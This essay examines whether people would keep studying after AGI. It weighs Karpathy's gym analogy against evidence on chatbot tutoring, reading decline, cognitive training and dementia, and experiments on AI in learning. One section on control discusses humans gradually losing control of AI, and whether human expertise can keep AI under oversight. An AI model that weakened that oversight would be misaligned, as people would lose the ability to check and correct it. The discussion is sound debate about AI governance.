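Chatbots have attracted much more voluntary use. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) found that about 10 percent of messages from ordinary users asked for tutoring or teaching, which came to roughly a quarter of a billion messages a day by mid-2025. This is the best evidence for Karpathy's claim about tutors, since nobody makes people ask. Many of these users must have had homework to do, though, and the figure does not separate them from people who were just curious.

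Students do not always use chatbots as tutors. In 2025, Anthropic analysed university students' conversations with its Claude models and found that in nearly half of them, students sought answers or finished work with little back-and-forth. That may be sensible for a student with a deadline. After AGI there might be no assignments, so students would not be tempted to cheat, but many would also lose their reason for opening the chatbot.

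### Reading for pleasure and computing degrees

Reading is already a form of voluntary study for some people, and libraries lend free books at every level of difficulty. Yet fewer Americans read for pleasure than 20 years ago. An analysis by University College London and the University of Florida of surveys of more than 230,000 people found that reading for pleasure fell 40 percent between 2003 and 2023, according to *Americans spend less time reading for fun and more time on screens* (El-Naas, 2025). *U.S. Leisure Reading Has Fallen 40% Since 2003, Study Finds* (Particle.news) puts the share who read on a typical day at about 28 percent in 2004 and 16 percent in 2023. In 2025 it was still about 16 percent.

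People who do read now read for longer, averaging about 97 minutes on a day when they read, up from about 83. The decline in reading was steepest among Black Americans, people in rural areas, and those with less money or education. Reading has therefore become more concentrated among people who already have advantages, as exercise is. Lack of access to books seems unlikely to explain most of the decline, since e-books have made books easier to get. Competition from screens is a more plausible explanation, and it would be at least as strong if people had more free time and better AI entertainment.

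Student interest in computer science has fallen when the subject looked less useful for getting a job. American enrolment grew for more than a decade while programmers were in demand. Then hiring of new graduates weakened, and students began to worry that AI would write the code. In autumn 2025, 62 percent of the departments that answered a Computing Research Association survey reported fewer undergraduates in computing. The number of new computer science students at American research universities also fell after the dot-com crash, by about half between 2000 and 2007.

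So job prospects strongly affect what people study, but these students could choose other degrees, and someone who leaves computer science for nursing is still studying for a job. We also don't know how many of those who stayed loved the subject and how many still expected it to pay. We therefore can't infer from enrolment figures how many people would study if no degree led to a job.

### Graham's divided world

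A year before Karpathy's interview, the programmer and essayist Paul Graham used the same comparison to make a gloomier prediction. Graham (2024) argued in *Writes and Write-Nots* that in a couple of decades few people will be able to write. Writing well is hard because it requires clear thinking, but many jobs demand it, so nearly everyone in them had to learn. Now AI can do the writing at school and at work, and the pressure to learn has almost gone. Graham expects adequate writers to disappear, leaving only good writers and people who can't write.

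He compared this to physical strength. Before industrialisation, most jobs made people strong, but now only those who choose to work out are strong. He wrote that there will still be smart people, "but only those who choose to be". He considers this worse than the loss of blacksmiths, because he believes some kinds of thinking can only be done by writing.

Karpathy and Graham agree that studying will become a choice. They disagree about how many people will choose it, and the evidence on leisure and reading fits Graham's view better. But the data on exercise do not support his claim that the middle will vanish. According to official figures for 2024, about 27 percent of American adults met one part of the exercise guidelines but not the other, slightly more than the 26 percent who met both. Many people might likewise keep writing a little, and not very well.

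Graham's prediction also assumes that schools will stop making children write. But schools could have pupils write essays by hand in class, just as they still require physical education even though few jobs need strength. Most people would then learn to write at least passably as children, and would face the choice Graham describes only later, when deciding whether to keep it up.

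## Is training the mind like training the body?

Training the mind is only partly like training the body. Both require effort, since people learn little from an answer that a chatbot writes for them. But the health benefits of exercise are better established than those of study, and learning is harder to show off than muscle. Knowledge may also remain useful in a way that muscle has not, if people need it to supervise AI systems.

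### Health

The obvious mental counterpart of physical health is staying sharp in old age. An American trial called ACTIVE tested whether training helps. In 1998 and 1999 it recruited 2,802 people aged 65 and over and randomly assigned them to training in memory, reasoning or visual speed, or to no training. The memory group learned techniques for remembering words, and the reasoning group practised finding patterns in series. The speed group identified an object flashed in the middle of a screen while also spotting one near the edge, and the flashes got shorter as people improved. Each course lasted up to ten sessions over five or six weeks. Some of those who completed at least eight sessions were randomly chosen for refreshers about one and three years later.

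*Impact of cognitive training on claims-based diagnosed dementia over 20 years* (Coe, Miller and colleagues, 2026) used medical insurance claims to follow 2,021 of these people. None of the three courses significantly reduced dementia diagnoses overall. The result that made the news came from the subgroup who had speed training and refreshers. Of these, 105 out of 264 (40 percent) were diagnosed, compared with 239 out of 491 (49 percent) in the untrained group, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Cognitive Speed Training Linked to Lower Dementia Incidence* (2026). The estimated reduction in the rate of diagnosis was 25 percent, with a margin of error from 5 to 41 percent. Speed training without refreshers made no difference.

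The statistician Baptiste Leurent called the evidence questionable in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study looking at cognitive training and dementia*. Only people who had finished most of the course could get refreshers, so the subgroup may have left out those in poorer health, while the untrained group included everyone. The researchers also made six such comparisons without allowing for the chance that one would look significant by luck. A fairer test compares people in the speed group who got refreshers with those who qualified but, by chance, did not. Coe and colleagues found a 19 percent lower rate in that comparison, but the margin of error included no effect. The finding is promising but too uncertain to count as an established benefit.

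Even if the speed exercise's effect on dementia holds up, it may not support Karpathy's prediction much. The memory and reasoning courses were the most like study, and neither had a clear effect on dementia. The speed exercise is closer to a video game. The researchers suspect that it worked because it adjusted its difficulty to each person, which is what Karpathy wants from a tutor. But they also suggest that it trained an unconscious habit, whereas the other courses taught facts and strategies, as most education does.

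Mental training also tends to have narrower effects than exercise. A person who takes up cycling will find it easier to climb stairs, but Gross, Rebok and Boot wrote in *NOVEL FINDINGS TWO DECADES FOLLOWING COGNITIVE TRAINING* (2019) that cognitive training usually fails to improve untrained abilities or everyday functioning. In a 2010 experiment led by the neuroscientist Adrian Owen, 11,430 people trained online for six weeks and improved at the tasks they practised, but not at others, even closely related ones. Speed training may be an exception. *Effects of Computerized Cognitive Training on Vesicular Acetylcholine Transporter Levels* cites studies in which it reduced at-fault car crashes by 48 percent, and falls among people at high risk by 31 percent. Those results concern one exercise, now part of a commercial program called BrainHQ, and don't show that other kinds of learning, such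 as studying Korean, would have the same benefits.

School seems to have wider effects than brain training. In *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?* (2018), the psychologists Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined studies of more than 600,000 people and estimated that each extra year of education raises IQ by about one to five points. Many of these studies used changes in school-leaving laws or age cut-offs, so the gain can't just reflect clever people staying in school longer. But a year of school involves far more learning time than a few hours a week, and most of the students were young.

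The Lancet Commission on dementia, a group of experts who review the evidence every few years, also found benefits from education. Its report, *Dementia prevention, intervention, and care* (Livingston, Huntley and colleagues, 2024), concluded that more education in childhood lowers the risk of dementia, and that mental activity in midlife makes a difference even to people who had little schooling. In one study it described, of 107,896 people in rich countries, those with mentally stimulating jobs had a 21 percent lower risk than those with unstimulating ones. This may be because people with sharper minds get more interesting jobs. But if the work itself protects them, AGI would take away mental exercise that people now get without trying, much as tractors took away physical exercise. People would then have a reason to study for the exercise, which a machine couldn't do for them.

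The Commission attributes about 5 percent of dementia cases to less education in early life and 2 percent to physical inactivity, according to the Star-Telegram. These shares depend on how common each risk is and on the assumption that each one causes dementia, so they don't mean that study protects the brain better than exercise does. The education figure also concerns childhood, while Karpathy is mostly talking about adults.

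In an Oxford trial of people who already had dementia, exercise improved their fitness but did not slow their mental decline (NIHR Oxford Biomedical Research Centre, *Exercise does not slow mental decline in people with dementia study finds*). But trials show that exercise also lowers blood pressure, prevents falls and eases depression. Livingston and colleagues recommend both exercise and mental activity, but found only weak evidence that computerised brain training has short-term benefits and none that it has lasting ones. Someone who wants to study purely for their health might do better to exercise instead.

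### Admiration

People can see that a body is trained, but they have to judge learning by what someone says, writes or solves. AI can now produce most of that for someone who has learned nothing. A well-written essay used to be decent evidence that its author had read and thought a good deal. Now anyone with a chatbot could have produced it. People can fake muscles too, with drugs or edited photographs, but not so easily in person.

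Cowen goes further in his July 2026 talk and predicts "way lower status" for universities. He thinks AI will make it harder to become an intellectual, but that each of the few who manage it will matter more. He also expects charisma to count for more. Charisma doesn't require beauty, since Napoleon had it and seems to have been short and ugly. Cowen guesses that about 85 percent of people would welcome a life with more attention to looks and less time spent reading.

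Karpathy's gym comparison supports his prediction that people will still admire the learned. People admire powerlifters even though a forklift can lift more, so being worse than a machine doesn't by itself stop a skill from being admired. Doubt about whether the person or the machine did the work would threaten that admiration. Powerlifters avoid this doubt by competing in front of judges, and contestants in Karpathy's imagined Olympics of knowledge could do the same. Everyday conversation would also show what people know, though less formally, at least until they can wear devices that discreetly give them the answers.

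Cowen, unlike Karpathy, is also describing a world where he expects plenty of jobs to remain, so he is partly predicting which talents will pay. If nobody could earn a living from any talent, knowledge would at least not lose out to charisma by paying less. Still, Cowen's prediction seems more likely for casual learning. Anyone can see the results of two years of weight training, but a person who has worked through an undergraduate physics course will find it hard to impress strangers with it. People who study for admiration will probably need a club, a contest or friends who know enough to be impressed.

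### Effort

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang has used the gym to argue against letting AI do coursework. In *The Incompatibilities Between Generative AI and Art*, a 2025 interview from Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities, he said students don't know what job they will do, and compared them to athletes training for a sport that nobody can yet name. In his analogy, writing essays is strength training, and getting ChatGPT to write them is "like bringing a forklift into the weight room", because the weight goes up but the student gets no stronger. Karpathy made much the same point in his 2024 post about effort.

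Chiang's students are training for future work, as athletes train for a sport. If AGI did that work instead, they would be like most people at the gym, who will never compete at anything. But Chiang's forklift point would still hold, because students who let AI do their exercises would not get the benefit of the training. Experiments support this point.

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, tested nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute maths sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and they took an exam without help. Some practised with only their books and notes. Others used GPT-4, either as an ordinary chatbot or in a version that teachers had set up to give hints but not answers. Compared with the students who had no AI, those with the ordinary chatbot scored 48 percent higher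 in practice but 17 percent lower in the exam, and they did not think they had learned less. Those with the hint version scored 127 percent higher in practice and about the same in the exam. GPT-4 got about half of the problems wrong, which may have contributed to the lower exam scores. Current models would make fewer mistakes, but that would make copying from them more tempting.

Greg Kestin and colleagues (2025) got a much better result in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*. They studied 194 Harvard students in a physics course for two weeks. In the first week, half the students had their lesson in class, with group work and help from instructors, and the other half had it at home with an AI tutor. They swapped in the second week. The instructors had given the tutor worked solutions and told it to go through them one step at a time. With the tutor, students typically learned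 more than twice as much, and spent 49 minutes on a lesson that took 60 in class. They were tested straight after the lessons, so we don't know how much they remembered later. They were also Harvard students taking a course for credit, so we can't infer much about people who would rather not study.

Adults learning without a teacher face the same choice. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library. Those who could use an AI assistant were not significantly faster, and they averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 percent for those without it. Assistant users who asked for explanations tended to do better than those who just had it write the code. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been more motivated to begin with.

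The gym comparison is misleading here. A personal trainer will not lift the weights for a tired client, but a chatbot can either coach learners or do the work for them, and learners can switch between the two in the middle of a problem. Schools can stop the chatbot from doing the work, as the teachers in Turkey did in the version that gave hints. After AGI, adults studying for pleasure would have to set that limit themselves.

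Some students already find it hard to stay motivated. Gireeja Ranade, who teaches at Berkeley, described two of them in a guest post on the mathematician Terence Tao's blog. One came to see her the day after news that AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, and asked to talk about it because they needed "therapy". Another, who used to be motivated, said "I don't feel like putting in any effort at all" now that models can do everything from a prompt. Ranade (2026), in *AI, Mathematics, Education, and a public goods problem*, recalled that her own generation had to struggle because they couldn't look answers up quickly, and that years of struggling somehow made them love it. Two students are weak evidence, but if people learn to enjoy mental effort because they can't avoid it, fewer may learn to enjoy it when AI lets them avoid it.

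### Control

A person can supervise a crane without strong arms, but may need knowledge to supervise an AI, because someone who can't follow the AI's reasoning can't tell whether to approve its proposals. If so, study would stay useful after machines had taken over the work, and Karpathy's slogan would be wrong.

Patel told Karpathy that studying for entertainment or self-improvement sounded different from studying to keep humanity in control of AI, and asked whether it would be fun for some people and empowerment for others. Karpathy conceded in reply that people would be playing a losing game in the long run. Patel then said that in such a world people might influence a decision because the AI asked for their approval, but not because they had invented anything. Karpathy answered "Maybe", and said that whatever influence people keep during the transition will probably go away.

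The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, agreed that disempowerment is a serious danger but thought education was the wrong remedy and highly unlikely to "turn losses into wins". Karpathy wants everyone to become superhuman in a certain sense, and Mowshowitz asked what good that would do, beyond being cool, if the competition were even more superhuman. He also found it odd to assume that people would still be around and going to the gym as if everything were normal. Earlier in the interview, Karpathy had called a gradual loss of control and understanding the most likely outcome. If people lose control of the machines, the machines will determine whether people have the leisure to study.

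Some mathematicians are less ready to give up. In *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, another guest post on Tao's blog, the computer scientist Amit Sahai (2026) imagined an AI that designs a one-terawatt fusion power plant using principles no human has thought of. Before anyone builds it, he wants communities of people to understand why it works and what would happen if it failed. A proof of its safety would not be enough, because it would apply only to a model of the plant, and someone has to judge whether the model is accurate. He proposes a "deployable intellectual reserve" of people trained to do this, with research groups spending a term or a year on each difficult set of ideas.

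Sahai takes seriously the reply that AI should answer these questions too, and he accepts that involving humans does not automatically improve a technical decision. His main answer is that people should not live with enormous decisions whose reasons no human community understands. This is a claim about values, so it could hold even if machines always judged better. Tao commented on a draft of the essay, but the argument is Sahai's. In *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world*, Tao (2026) later reported a British academy's similar conclusion that human expertise will be crucial for choosing questions and checking AI's results.

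Po-Shen Loh, a mathematician at Carnegie Mellon, expects far more such work. In *Why Do We Need Human Mathematicians Anymore?*, Loh (2026) argued that no species has ever handed control of its future to a much less capable one, so humans must keep control of AI in every industry. If industries commit to that, he thinks there will be more jobs than people to fill them, and the shortage of workers will force AI to slow down. But his observation about species could equally be a reason to expect humans to lose control. A company that cares less about oversight could also go faster by leaving the jobs unfilled.

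If Sahai or Loh is right, Karpathy's post-AGI world will arrive late or not at all, because some human work will still matter. Sahai's reserve would be more like a profession than a pastime, with groups paid to work on problems that other people need solved. It would give many talented people a reason to study, but not everyone. For most people, the more relevant question may be how much voters need to know to judge what the experts and their machines recommend.

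### When effort is optional

The philosopher Nick Bostrom questions whether people will always have to exercise and study to get the benefits. In *Deep Utopia* (2024) he distinguishes a world where machines do all the jobs from a more advanced one where people have no practical need to do anything. In the second, a drug or tiny medical robots could give someone an athlete's body without exercise. Machines could also put knowledge straight into a brain by changing the connections between its cells. Nobody knows how to do this today, and rewiring a brain would probably be much harder than building muscle. But weight-loss drugs already provide some of the benefits people go to the gym for.

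With that technology, people would no longer need to exercise for health or good looks, or study Korean in order to know it. Enjoyment would remain a reason to do both, although Bostrom points out that technology could also supply pleasure directly. To still exercise or study, a person would have to want the activity itself, not just the feeling or the result.

The philosopher Bernard Suits had already described such people in *The Grasshopper* (1978). He defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, for example, but he wouldn't be playing golf. In Suits's utopia, computers provide everything anyone wants, and the answers to all scientific questions are on file. One character, Seeker, still wants to discover the truth for himself, so he doesn't look it up, just as someone doing a crossword doesn't look at the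 solution. A student after AGI could do the same, even if the knowledge could be downloaded. Bostrom accepts that games could give people purposes of this kind.

Suits's answer shows that voluntary study would make sense, but it doesn't show that many people would want to study. Doing crosswords makes sense too, yet plenty of people dislike them. At the end of the book, the Grasshopper imagines that some people in his utopia will find a life of games hardly worth living. They persuade themselves that houses built by hand are better than those made by computers, and that scientific problems solved long ago need solving again. Eventually they declare the computers enemies of humanity and ban their use.
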